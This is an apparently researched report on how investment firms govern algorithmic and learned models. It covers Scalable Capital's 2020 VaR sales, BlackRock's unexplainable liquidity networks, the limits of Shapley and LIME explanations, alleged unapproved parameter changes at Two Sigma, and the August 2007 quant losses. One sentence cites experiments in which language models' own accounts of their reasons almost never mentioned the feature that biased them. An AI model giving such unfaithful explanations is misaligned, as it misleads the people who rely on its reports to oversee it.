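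By 2024, Scalable offered "world portfolios" with set equity allocations, such as 60% or 80%, and portfolios built around themes such as climate, alongside the VaR strategy. New clients could therefore choose a portfolio that does not sell assets in response to rising volatility. Scalable Capital's *Q2 2025 Weltportfolio ESG* (2025) shows that the firm was still running part of the world portfolio range in mid-2025. Scalable also stopped serving British retail clients directly in 2021. A growing company has other reasons to add products and leave markets, so neither change proves that it had lost confidence in the VaR method. Alby closed his VaR 20 account in 2021, after a total gain of 2.6% in about four years.

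### What a manager could have known in February

The claim that Scalable should not have sold is easier to make in hindsight. In February 2020 nobody knew that shares would start to recover in late March, or that central banks would intervene on such a scale. Even after the first rebound, Garnry wrote that many economists expected a bigger shock than in 2008, and pointed out that Saxo's defensive portfolio would benefit if shares resumed their fall. If shares had fallen further, Scalable's sales might well have looked wise.

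A manager could have known from the firm's own white paper how the program would behave if the market fell and recovered fast. The paper's VaR forecast for American shares was 53% on 13 January 2009, shortly before the end of a long bear market, and 27% in September 2014, after years of rising prices. For an account with a 15% limit that held only American shares and cash, those forecasts would allow about 28% in shares near the bottom and 56% after the long climb. A manager who had seen them had good reason to ask how the program would get back into the market after a crash, and could easily have tested it beforehand on a simulated sudden fall and rebound.

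The white paper answered that the program rebuilds riskier holdings quickly once markets return to normal. It supported this claim with simulated portfolios from 2000 to mid-2018, when major crashes lasted many months. A rebuilding pace that was quick relative to those crashes could still be far too slow for one that was over in five weeks.

Even a manager who knew of the weakness would have faced a hard decision in mid-March. The white paper treats the client's VaR limit as a binding constraint, so a manager who blocked the sales would have exposed clients to more forecast risk than they had agreed to, on a hunch that the market would recover. Helms and colleagues note that where expert teams monitor a robo-adviser's algorithm, they oversee the process as a whole and not individual investment decisions. The manager's own risk appetite would also have been an unreliable guide, since finance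 professionals in one experiment took less risk that March than they had before the crash. An override would have needed a rule agreed in advance with clients, such as a limit on how much the program could sell in a week or a schedule for buying back.

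## BlackRock's decision not to use models it could not explain

In November 2018 Stefano Pasquali, head of liquidity research at BlackRock, told the Risk USA conference that the firm, the world's largest asset manager, had built two neural networks that beat other models in tests but had decided not to use them. One forecast how much the market would trade, and the other how much money investors might withdraw from funds. Pasquali said his team had been unable to explain the output to senior management, who "want to see something they can understand," according to Risk.net's *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*.

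Unlike the programs at Betterment and Scalable Capital, BlackRock's networks were learned models with no written rules for a manager to read. The networks forecast risks for funds and did not manage robo-adviser accounts, but a robo-adviser that used a learned model would have the same problem.

### What a liquidity model is for

An asset is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly without pushing down the price. Most mutual funds let investors withdraw money on any business day, even when the bonds in the fund would take weeks to sell. Managers therefore need to forecast both the withdrawals and the market's capacity to absorb sales.

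Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of bonds, and its managers want to keep their sales to at most 10% of each day's trading in those bonds. In a calm week, investors withdraw 2% of the fund, or $20 million, and the market trades $200 million of the bonds a day, so the fund can raise the money in one day. In a crisis, investors withdraw 10%, or $100 million, while daily trading halves to $100 million. The fund can sell only $10 million a day, so it needs ten days. A model that looked adequate in the calm week could leave the managers badly short of cash in the crisis.

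Forced sales can also worsen the crisis by pushing prices down, which frightens more investors into withdrawing. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, describes a similar spiral in which scarce funding and thin trading make each other worse.

Data on bond trading are sparse even in good times. Kilburn's *Firms Eye Machine Learning for Liquidity Risk Models* reports that less than 2% of bonds trade on any given day. The article describes how firms prepared for an SEC rule that makes funds sort their holdings into four liquidity classes by how many days a sale would take. State Street, a financial services company, used a sequence of simple models, each of which a manager could follow on paper. If a bond had not traded for a month, the company looked at similar bonds from the same issuer, then at bonds in the same sector, and finally at broad features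 such as credit rating and maturity.

Bloomberg, the data company, used a neural network for American municipal bonds. It trained the network on the roughly 10% of bonds with recent trades, using about 50 features of each, and applied it to the other 90%. Pasquali also thought neural networks suited the modelling of liquidity. In *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, an earlier Risk.net article, he called liquidity "highly non-linear", meaning that effects do not simply add up or grow in proportion. For example, a market fall twice as deep may cause far more than twice the withdrawals.

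### A regression and a network side by side

Take an invented model that forecasts what percentage of a fund investors will withdraw next week. It has two inputs. *F* is the market's fall over the past week, in per cent. *E* is the number of percentage points by which a few large investors' share of the fund exceeds its usual 20%. A regression fits one number to each input:

$$\text{withdrawals} = 1 + 0.4F + 0.05E$$

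A manager can see directly from this that each extra point the market falls adds 0.4 points to the forecast, however much of the fund the large investors own. A manager who doubts that claim knows to challenge the 0.4 figure.

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs zero unless the total passes a threshold. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the forecasts fit past data. Adding a single unit of this kind to a regression might give:

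$$\text{withdrawals} = 1 + 0.2F + 0.025E + 0.6\max(0,\ F + 0.25E - 10)$$

The last term is zero in most weeks. It becomes nonzero when a sharp fall coincides with a high concentration of large investors, who may all rush to exit at once.

| Network's forecast | Large investors hold 20% | Large investors hold 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No market fall | 1% | 2% |
| 10% market fall | 3% | 10% |

The regression would forecast only 7% for the worst case, because it cannot represent the rush. A patient manager could still read a network with one such unit, but nobody could read one with thousands, each switching on in different conditions and feeding into others. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time.

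### Explaining one forecast

Suppose the market has fallen 10%, large investors hold 60% of the fund, and the network forecasts withdrawals of 10%. If a senior manager asks why, analysts who cannot read the network can still change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

The most popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between today's forecast and a baseline forecast. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

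$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of inputs and *S* is any group of inputs without *i*. The term *v(S)* is the model's forecast when the inputs in *S* have today's values and the rest have their baseline values. In effect, the analyst switches the inputs from baseline to today's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the forecast when *i* is switched.

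Two inputs can be switched in two orders. The baseline is a week with no market fall and the investors' share at its usual 20%, for which the network forecasts 1%. Switching the market fall first raises the forecast from 1% to 3%, and then switching the investors' share raises it to 10%. In the other order, the share raises the forecast from 1% to 2%, and the market fall raises it from 2% to 10%. The market fall's contribution is the average of 2 and 8 points, or 5, and the investors' share's contribution is the average of 7 and 1, or 4. These add up to the full 9-point difference.

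Each additional input doubles the number of combinations. A network with 50 inputs, like Bloomberg's, has more than a quadrillion, so software such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the model's structure.

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A widely used version, LIME, generates many slightly altered copies of today's inputs, runs the network on each, and fits a regression to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. In the example, this would produce:

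$$\text{withdrawals} \approx 10 + 0.8(F - 10) + 0.175(E - 40)$$

The manager learns that, in conditions close to today's, the forecast would rise by about 0.8 points if the market fell another point. That is useful for thinking about tomorrow, but the surrogate can be badly wrong in other conditions. For an ordinary week, with *F* and *E* both at zero, it gives −5%, which would mean a net inflow, while the network's own forecast is a 1% withdrawal. Analysts can instead fit a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to the network's forecasts across all past data. This surrogate roughly describes the whole model but is less accurate for any single day.

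A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result. If the firm's alarm sounds at 5%, the forecast would have only just reached that level if the market had fallen 3.75% instead of 10%, or if large investors had held about 31% of the fund instead of 60%. Both explanations are correct, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the software weighs a percentage point of market decline against a percentage point of ownership. The second may be more useful to a manager, who cannot stop the market from falling but might be able to limit how much of a fund large investors own.

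### Where the explanations break down

Even exact Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose an analyst uses as the baseline a bad week in which the market fell 8% and large investors held their usual 20%. The network forecasts 2.6% for that week. Repeating the calculation attributes only 1 point to the market fall and 6.4 points to the investors' share. A manager would mainly blame the market after seeing the first result, but would blame the investors after seeing the second. Both calculations are correct, but a senior manager looking at a finished chart may not know that somebody had to choose a baseline.

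Practical versions are less reliable than the exact calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation can misrepresent what the model did, that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. *Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu about language models in finance, adds that LIME can rank the inputs differently when run twice on the same case. A language model's own account of its reasons is no more reliable. The paper cites controlled experiments in which only one of 426 biased answers mentioned the feature that had biased it.

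The worst problem for a firm facing a crisis is that an explanation of past forecasts may reveal nothing about the next one. Suppose the largest weekly market fall in the network's training data was 15%. If the market then falls 30% while large investors hold 60% of the fund, the network forecasts withdrawals of 26%. A second network is identical except for one extra unit, which adds max(0, *F* − 15) to the forecast, where *F* is the market fall in percent. That unit adds nothing in any week on record, so the two networks have the same test results and the same Shapley values for all of those weeks. Yet the second network forecasts withdrawals of 41% for the 30% fall.

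Running both networks on a simulated crash is worthwhile because it could reveal the difference to a manager. But the manager still would not know which forecast to believe, because nobody has data from a real crash like it.

Investors' behaviour can also change while the inputs stay within their old range. If a central bank promises to buy bonds, large investors may keep their money invested in conditions that used to make them withdraw it. The network would still forecast heavy withdrawals, and an accurate explanation would show how it produced the wrong forecast. In a conference abstract on credit models, Tahvildari argues that lenders should keep auditing the explanations as the data drift, because most monitoring covers only predictive performance.

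### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation simple enough to understand must be wrong about the model somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. The surrogate that predicts a 5% inflow in an ordinary week is a small example of such an error. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are usually less accurate, particularly when the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

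The evidence on accuracy is mixed. State Street told Kilburn that it had tried AI approaches but could not conclude that they would improve its liquidity model. BlackRock's networks did better than the alternatives in its own tests. Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, found a large advantage for random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. The forests' error score for forecasts of severe stress in currency markets three months ahead was 27% lower than that of a simple regression on past values. A regression with 44 predictors did not match this, and its error score for the US Treasury market twelve months ahead was 18% higher than the simple regression's.

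This is a problem for Rudin's position, because the gain was in forecasts of stress, where a fund most needs it. But random forests build their forecasts from outcomes in the training data, so they cannot predict stress worse than anything in it. The data began in 2003 and covered the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. That is better than most firms' records, but it still includes very few crises.

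The opposing view is that a firm should judge a model mainly by its performance and limit the damage it can do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They would let financial firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its output and strengthen human oversight. It could also install circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still want firms to use explanation methods, preferably several at once. Supervisors have also begun to set their own requirements.

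A circuit breaker that shuts off a liquidity model in a crisis removes the forecast just when managers need to know how much cash to raise. The firm would have to keep a simpler model running and make sure its staff trusted it, so part of the case for readable models still holds.

BlackRock's caution looks reasonable, because there were so few past crises to test on that its networks' better average score was weak evidence of how they would perform in the next one. The firm's stated reason is less satisfactory. It implies that the networks might have been put into use if someone had produced a chart that convinced senior managers, even though the chart would not have made the forecasts any safer in a new kind of crisis.

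A readable model does not guarantee a good result, as Scalable Capital's losses in 2020 showed. Readability gives managers a chance to spot a weakness beforehand, but they still have to look for it.

A firm can also run both kinds of model but base its decisions only on the readable one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body of insurance supervisors has made a similar suggestion, which would let insurers use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. In the invented example, the regression forecasts 7% and the network 10%. The gap would prompt a manager to ask about the large investors, but the decision would still be based on the regression.

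The case for simplicity is even stronger in robo-advice. Bianchi and Brière (2021) argue in *Robo-Advising* that some forms of AI could be undesirable even where they are feasible, because recommendations need to be easy to explain. A service that mostly needs to hold and rebalance a diversified portfolio has less to gain from a better forecast than a fund that must meet withdrawals in a crisis.

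### What firms do now

BlackRock continued to use machine learning. Pasquali co-wrote a company paper, Novick, Fox and colleagues (2019), which describes how the firm used it and suggests best practices for asset managers and regulators. A later Risk.net report, *BlackRock, State Street, AB are making AI work in risk*, describes fund managers using AI for tasks such as checking how easily bonds will trade.

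Other firms have made different choices. JP Morgan launched a deep neural network in 2019 to place currency orders, but later phased it out in favour of simpler models that were easier to explain to clients, according to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. Bloomberg kept its machine-learning liquidity models and tried to persuade sceptics to trust them. *How Bloomberg got liquidity seekers to trust its machine learning models* reports that the company planned to add more measures of how the models work to its terminals in 2024.

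It is hard to tell how many investment firms rely on learned models. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* reports that 55% of asset managers in a February 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer said AI was part of the investment process for at least one strategy. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* looked at about 3,200 strategies and found meaningful use concentrated in fewer than 20 firms. Morningstar partly blames loose definitions and marketing, which probably explain much of the difference.

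Opacity is a common worry among asset managers, but seldom the only one. IT-Online's *Asset managers worried about the risks of AI* (2026) reports a survey by the software vendor Clearwater Analytics in which 64% of asset managers were concerned about transparency, explainability and bias, and 67% about data quality and governance. Funds Europe's *The AI limitation that keeps investment leaders awake at night* (2026) cites Mercer's finding that 69% of firms saw data quality and access as their main barrier to using AI.

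Capital Brief's *AI is killing the 'black box' quant fund, BlackRock's Chantal Giles says* reports a speech in Sydney by Giles, the firm's head of wealth for Australasia. She said the "black box" of quantitative investing was dead because BlackRock could give all the reasons why a stock was in a portfolio. Knowing why the firm holds a stock today is useful, but it doesn't show what the model will sell in a crash. Another BlackRock executive is more guarded. In *Why Models Alone Won't Save Asset Managers*, Ratcliffe (2025) considers human judgement vital when events invalidate a model's assumptions, and wants stress tests to anticipate new kinds of crisis as well as repeat old ones.

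Pasquali's difficulty with senior managers persists elsewhere in finance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. Most treated accuracy and regulatory compliance as preconditions for using a model, while ease of understanding largely determined whether colleagues would adopt it. One interviewee had shown SHAP charts for a credit model to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team could not understand the charts, so the interviewee had to sort the effects by hand into plain categories, such as "linear" and "inverse".

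Another interviewee used a language model to turn Shapley values into readable prose. Errors may enter when the credit or liquidity model is summarised as Shapley values, or when those values are put into prose for the manager, so a third interviewee insisted on constant manual checks. Even an accurate, readable explanation may not help people catch a model's mistakes, a question researchers have tested in separate experiments.

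A more modest approach is to treat explanations as leads. The BIS working paper *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025) describes a neural network that reads more than 100 daily indicators and forecasts gaps between currency prices that normally close within seconds. When it raises an alert, the indicators with the highest weights guide a search of the news. In case studies, these searches found discussion of the relevant pressures days before the turbulence. An analyst can then check the suspected cause against evidence from outside the model.

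Researchers at banks are also trying to understand the networks' internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two Barclays analysts about using it to monitor AI. In principle, it could reveal a dormant unit like the one in the second network above, which no explanation of past forecasts would show.

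Amadeo Alentorn, who runs the systematic equity team at the fund company Jupiter, told DAS INVESTMENT in *Amadeo Alentorn von Jupiter* that the company's models analyse about 7,000 shares a day and that a team member reviews the trades they propose. Team members take turns, each covering one day a week. The reviewer can question a strange order without understanding every step that led to it, as long as the order is still waiting for review.

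## Unapproved changes to live models at Two Sigma

An explanation of a model helps a manager only if it describes the model that is trading. Between November 2021 and August 2023, an employee at Two Sigma, an American hedge fund firm that invests by algorithm, changed the parameters of 14 forecasting models after the firm had approved them. The managers responsible for the models did not know, so an explanation given to them might not have described the models in use. Compared with the approved settings, the changes earned some funds over $400 million extra and cost others about $165 million.

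In its settlement order, the SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma had known for years about the weakness that made this possible. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). Two Sigma is not a robo-adviser, and no market crisis exposed the problem, but a robo-adviser that used learned models would also have to control who could change the models' stored parameters.

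### Code in one place, parameters in another

A forecasting model consists of code, which sets out the calculation, and parameters, which are the numbers the calculation uses. In the previous section's regression for fund withdrawals, the code multiplies the inputs and adds up the results, and the parameters are 1, 0.4 and 0.05. Changing the 0.4 to zero removes the effect of market falls from the forecast, even though the code is still exactly what the firm approved.

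Two Sigma kept its model code in a protected file. The models consisted of thousands of lines of Java, according to *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zuckerman and Chung (2023). The parameters of machine-learning models, which determine how those models behave, outgrew the file, so the firm moved them to a database. Ten million parameters, for example, take up 40 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly a hundred times as much as 10,000 lines of code. The database had less protection than the code file. Numerous employees had unrestricted access to it and could change a model without review or approval, according to a summary of the order by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

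The firm had an approval procedure for new models and large changes, but nobody checked afterwards that the parameters in the database were still the approved ones. Somebody also had to decide what counted as a large change, which is hard with a learned model because one parameter out of ten million may affect the firm's trades more than thousands of the others combined.

A simple robo-adviser can be checked without special tools. An employee could compare the 65 inputs behind Wealthfront's classic portfolios with the approved list in a few minutes. Nobody could do this for a learned model with ten million numbers, so a firm that moves from written rules to learned models loses this check unless it builds a replacement.

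### Warnings from 2019 onwards

Employees warned about the open database and proposed solutions in March 2019, 32 months before the unapproved changes began. Staff raised the problem again in a January 2022 memorandum, about two months after the first changes. The firm did not discover the changes until 19 months after that memorandum.

In May 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote a whole section of the database, including parameters for several models, which showed that the danger was real. The firm introduced a procedure in which staff filed tickets, or logged requests, but nobody reviewed them.

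An unread ticket may help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop a bad change. It may even make matters worse, because an honest employee who files one can reasonably assume that somebody has looked at it, and a senior manager who hears that a procedure now exists may stop worrying.

The accident was also much easier to notice than a deliberate change. A model that has lost its parameters will probably fail or produce absurd forecasts, whereas a model with one altered setting can still produce sensible ones.

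It is not clear why a firm with about 2,000 employees left a known weakness open for so long. One possible reason is a feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. In March 2023 the firm disclosed that their disagreements were affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering work, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that Overdeck oversaw the researchers who designed the models and Siegel the engineers who built the underlying systems. A database of model parameters falls between those two areas. But this explanation is only a guess, and staff had first reported the weakness four years before the disclosure.

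A more mundane explanation is that open access was convenient, because researchers have to refit learned models as new data arrive and every approval slows them down.

### The setting that kept models apart

The order describes a setting called a decorrelation parameter, which reduces the overlap between a new model and the ones a firm already runs. Firms combine many models because each may capture a pattern that the others don't. If a new model's predictions mostly match an old one's, a firm that acts fully on both is making much of the same bet twice.

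Take a toy example with invented numbers. An existing model asks for 100 shares of a company. A new model asks for 80, but 60 of those repeat the first model's request, so only 20 reflect anything new. If *d* is the decorrelation parameter, the fund holds:

$$\text{total} = 100 + 80 - 60d$$

The total is 120 shares when the parameter is fully on (*d* = 1) and 180 when it is zero. Two Sigma's models produced forecasts, not share counts, so the real adjustment was more complicated, but the principle is the same.

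| Toy example | Parameter on | Parameter at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the existing model asks for | 100 | 100 |
| Shares the new model adds | 20 | 80 |
| Total holding | 120 | 180 |
| Profit on the new model's shares if the price rises $1 | $20 | $80 |
| Fund's loss if the price falls $10 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Days needed to sell everything at 20 shares a day | 6 | 9 |
| Shares to sell if staff remove the new model | 20 | 80 |

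A modeller whose pay depends on the new model's profits has a reason to prefer the right-hand column, where the new model appears to earn four times as much even though three quarters of its profit comes from repeating the older model. The SEC alleges essentially this in a civil suit against the modeller, Jian Wu. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate other models' forecasts. The firm therefore overestimated how much alpha (return above the market's) his models found that its other models had missed, according to the complaint quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*.

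The fund in the example holds 50% more shares than it should, so its gains and losses are both 50% larger. This helps explain how the same kind of change could benefit some Two Sigma funds and harm others.

In a crash, the altered setting would also interfere with a manager's attempt to step in. A manager who relied on the approved version would expect selling the holding to take six days, but it would take nine. If the manager removed the new model to reduce risk, the fund would have to sell 80 shares into a falling market instead of 20. Even a manager who noticed the danger, had the authority to act and did so in time could be surprised by the result.

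### Why the returns gave no warning

In early press coverage, Zuckerman and Chung reported $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses, slightly higher than the SEC's figures. The funds that gained included some in which the firm's own executives and employees invested, while clients bore most of the losses. Zuckerman and Chung also reported that Wu had made the changes in two stages over the previous year, but the SEC later dated the first change to November 2021.

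The firm's funds came out well ahead overall on either set of figures. Clients in the funds that lost money did not share in the other funds' gains. The overall gain also did not prove that the changes were an improvement, since a larger bet makes more money if the market happens to move in its favour.

The losses measure how far funds fell short of what they would have earned with the approved parameters. A fund could have "lost" money in this sense while its value was rising. The $165 million total was less than 0.3% of the $60 billion that Two Sigma managed, over 21 months. Some funds must have lost a larger share, but returns vary so much for ordinary reasons that a manager watching performance alone had little chance of spotting the problem.

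Two Sigma discovered the unapproved changes in the summer of 2023 by comparing its models. Executives learned that some of the firm's trading models had become more closely correlated than expected, and they traced the changes to Wu.

### What would have caught the changes

An automatic comparison would have cost the firm little and probably been sufficient. Software can reduce a file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one digit in the file. When the firm approved a model, it could have recorded the hash of the parameters and stored it where modellers could not edit it. The trading system could then have recomputed the hash each morning and, if the two codes differed, stopped the model from trading until somebody found out why. This check should have exposed both the accidental overwrite and the unapproved changes by the next morning, without anyone needing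 to understand the parameters.

But a hash can't show whether a change matters. If researchers refit a model every night, its hash will change each time, and whoever approves the new versions will soon do so without checking them. A firm can reduce this problem by approving the refitting procedure in advance and locking the settings that refitting shouldn't change. A decorrelation parameter would be a sensible one to lock.

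A firm can also run the approved version alongside the live one, without letting the approved version trade, and compare their orders. In the toy example, one version would order 120 shares and the other 180. This takes more computing power than computing a hash, but it lets managers see how much the orders differ and judge whether that matters.

Two Sigma eventually compared its models with one another. This method might have worked much earlier if the firm had recorded each model's expected overlap with the others at approval and set an alarm for any sharp increase. It is less certain, however, because models can also become more similar without unapproved changes, such as when one trend dominates the market.

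All of these methods detect a change after someone has made it. To prevent unapproved changes, the firm could have let modellers propose new parameters but required a second person to release them. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative finance with no inside knowledge of the case, told Zuckerman and Chung that well-run firms require disclosure and approval of every change. Someone close to the events objected that Wu had adjusted only the models' calibration, not the models themselves. That distinction is close to meaningless for a learned model, because the fitted numbers determine what it does. The objection does show how a procedure limited to "large changes" lets a modeller decide, honestly or otherwise, that a change is routine.

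Prosecutors also allege that Wu secretly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. Comparing live parameters with approved ones could not reveal this, because the firm would be running the model it had approved on the basis of misleading tests. The remedy is for someone other than the modeller to choose the test data and run the tests.

Strict control of changes can cause harmful delays, particularly in a crisis. In March 2020, Saxo's staff added short-term government bonds to a live model because it could not otherwise meet its risk target. If they had needed a committee's approval, the model might have run for days without being able to meet that target. A firm therefore needs an urgent route that lets a second person approve a change within minutes, with a full review afterwards. Even with this route, change control is only one part of what a firm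 needs in order to step in.

### The charges against the modeller

In September 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Each of the three counts carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. According to the indictment, as summarised in the office's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu covertly changed models after the firm had released them, which inflated his pay for the year to about $23 million. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

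If that last allegation is true, Wu could still alter live parameters after the firm had begun to discover the unapproved changes. A firm that suspects tampering should first remove write access and copy the database. Otherwise it may lose the evidence, and it cannot be sure which version of the models it is trading with while it investigates.

In a December 2023 court petition, before he was charged, Wu denied responsibility for the losses. He blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the SEC's later findings about open access make it plausible. If it is true, an unapproved change was not by itself a sign of dishonesty. The fraud case depends much more on the allegations that he told the firm copied forecasts were original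 and hid the changes afterwards, which common practice would not excuse.

Wu's pay might have prompted a closer look. According to the petition, he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, so his 2022 package was about eight times the previous year's. An increase that large would justify rerunning the models from their approved parameters before paying him, even if an excellent year could explain it.

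The case has not reached trial. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges and that they want to seize his Manhattan apartment. News outlets had reported no arrest, plea or judgment by early December 2026. The SEC's civil suit seeks the return of his alleged gains, a penalty and an industry ban. The allegations in both cases remain unproven.

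### An adviser's duty to look after its models

An investment adviser owes its clients a duty of care. The SEC found that Two Sigma had breached its fiduciary duties by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models, and its order against the firm did not depend on whether Wu was guilty of fraud. On this reading, a firm's duty extends beyond designing and testing a good model to protecting it while it is running. The firm can breach that duty by leaving a serious weakness unfixed after staff have reported it.

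The firm's knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. Two Sigma's staff had described the danger and suggested remedies, so the firm could not call the episode unforeseeable. The order offers less guidance to a firm that has never looked for such weaknesses, or to one that finds a weakness and needs three months to fix it. More than four years was plainly too long, but the case does not establish how quickly a firm must act.

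The SEC also charged Two Sigma with deficient policies, and one of its two advisory companies with failing to supervise the employee. A separate charge concerned agreements that departing staff had to sign between April 2019 and February 2024, declaring that they had made no complaint to a government agency. The $90 million settled all of these charges, not only those over the model failures. The agreements are relevant to oversight because employees were the first to notice the open database. If a firm discourages employees from going to a regulator, the regulator is less likely to hear about warnings the firm ignores.

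Because Two Sigma settled, no court tested the SEC's interpretation. The SEC issued the order four days before a change of administration, and it may now be less inclined to bring such a case. Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the agency's new preference for fraud cases over technical violations has led to a drastic fall in enforcement. The SEC filed 200 enforcement actions in the last three months of 2024 (Morrison Foerster), compared with 348 in the whole year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026). It still treats harm to investors as a priority, and ignoring warnings until clients lost $165 million would be hard to call a merely technical violation. But the SEC might not pursue a firm that left a similar database open without causing losses.

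## Similar models selling together, from August 2007 to simulated AI traders

The altered setting at Two Sigma made the firm's models overlap, which the firm eventually discovered by comparing them. Managers can't compare models across firms because competitors keep their holdings secret. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative equity funds suffered record losses, probably because they held similar positions and reduced them at the same time.

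Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short an equal value of shares ranked poorly, so gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should roughly cancel out. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to that point. Goldman Sachs' chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution, so the risk estimates behind that remark must have been badly wrong.

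### Rebuilding the week from public prices

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, both at MIT, had no access to any fund's records. They took a simple, published strategy and calculated what it would have earned each day on about 3,700 American shares. The strategy gives share *i* this weight:

$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}\,(R_i - R_m)$$

*N* is the number of shares, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the share's return yesterday, and *R<sub>m</sub>* is the average return of all the shares. The minus sign makes the strategy contrarian, so it buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners as a bet that prices will partly reverse.

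| August 2007 | Contrarian strategy | With 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |
| Sum of the five days | −0.43% | −1.72% | +1.57% |

Leverage made the week's losses dangerous. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same opportunities, so a fund needed positions about four times as large to earn what it had in 1998. That meant leverage of roughly 8 to 1 under the regulatory definition, which divides the sum of long and short positions by capital. For example, $25 million of capital might support $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales.

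Khandani and Lo inferred that someone had quickly liquidated a large market-neutral portfolio. The wider market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad economic news could not explain the losses. The losses were heaviest in medium-sized companies, where market-neutral funds probably concentrated their trading. Friday's rebound is the most persuasive evidence, because a forced sale depresses a share price only until the seller has finished, whereas bad news about a company lowers it for good. The seller may have been a fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on mortgages in July and sold shares because it could sell them quickly.

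This evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo stress that it is tentative. Their strategy ignores trading costs and stands in for many different funds. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used individual transactions and five common ways of picking shares. They found signs of several waves of selling, starting in July, rather than one sudden sale. A 45-minute burst came on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, some of the short-term traders who usually take the other side of such sales seem to have withdrawn, so each sale moved prices further.

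### What holding and cutting cost

No public record shows what each fund did that week, but the leveraged returns above show roughly what different decisions would have cost. These figures add up the daily returns and assume, generously, that reducing positions cost nothing.

| Manager's decision | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept all positions | −1.7% |
| Halved positions on Wednesday evening | −7.8% |
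| Halved positions on Thursday evening | −13.6% |
| Closed all positions on Wednesday evening | −14.0% |
| Closed all positions on Thursday evening | −25.4% |

Khandani and Lo report the same pattern among real investors, though without fund-by-fund figures. Investors who cut their risk during August suffered most, while many long-term investors made money that month. The second paper estimates that managers who stayed fully invested had recovered most or all of their losses by Monday 13 August.

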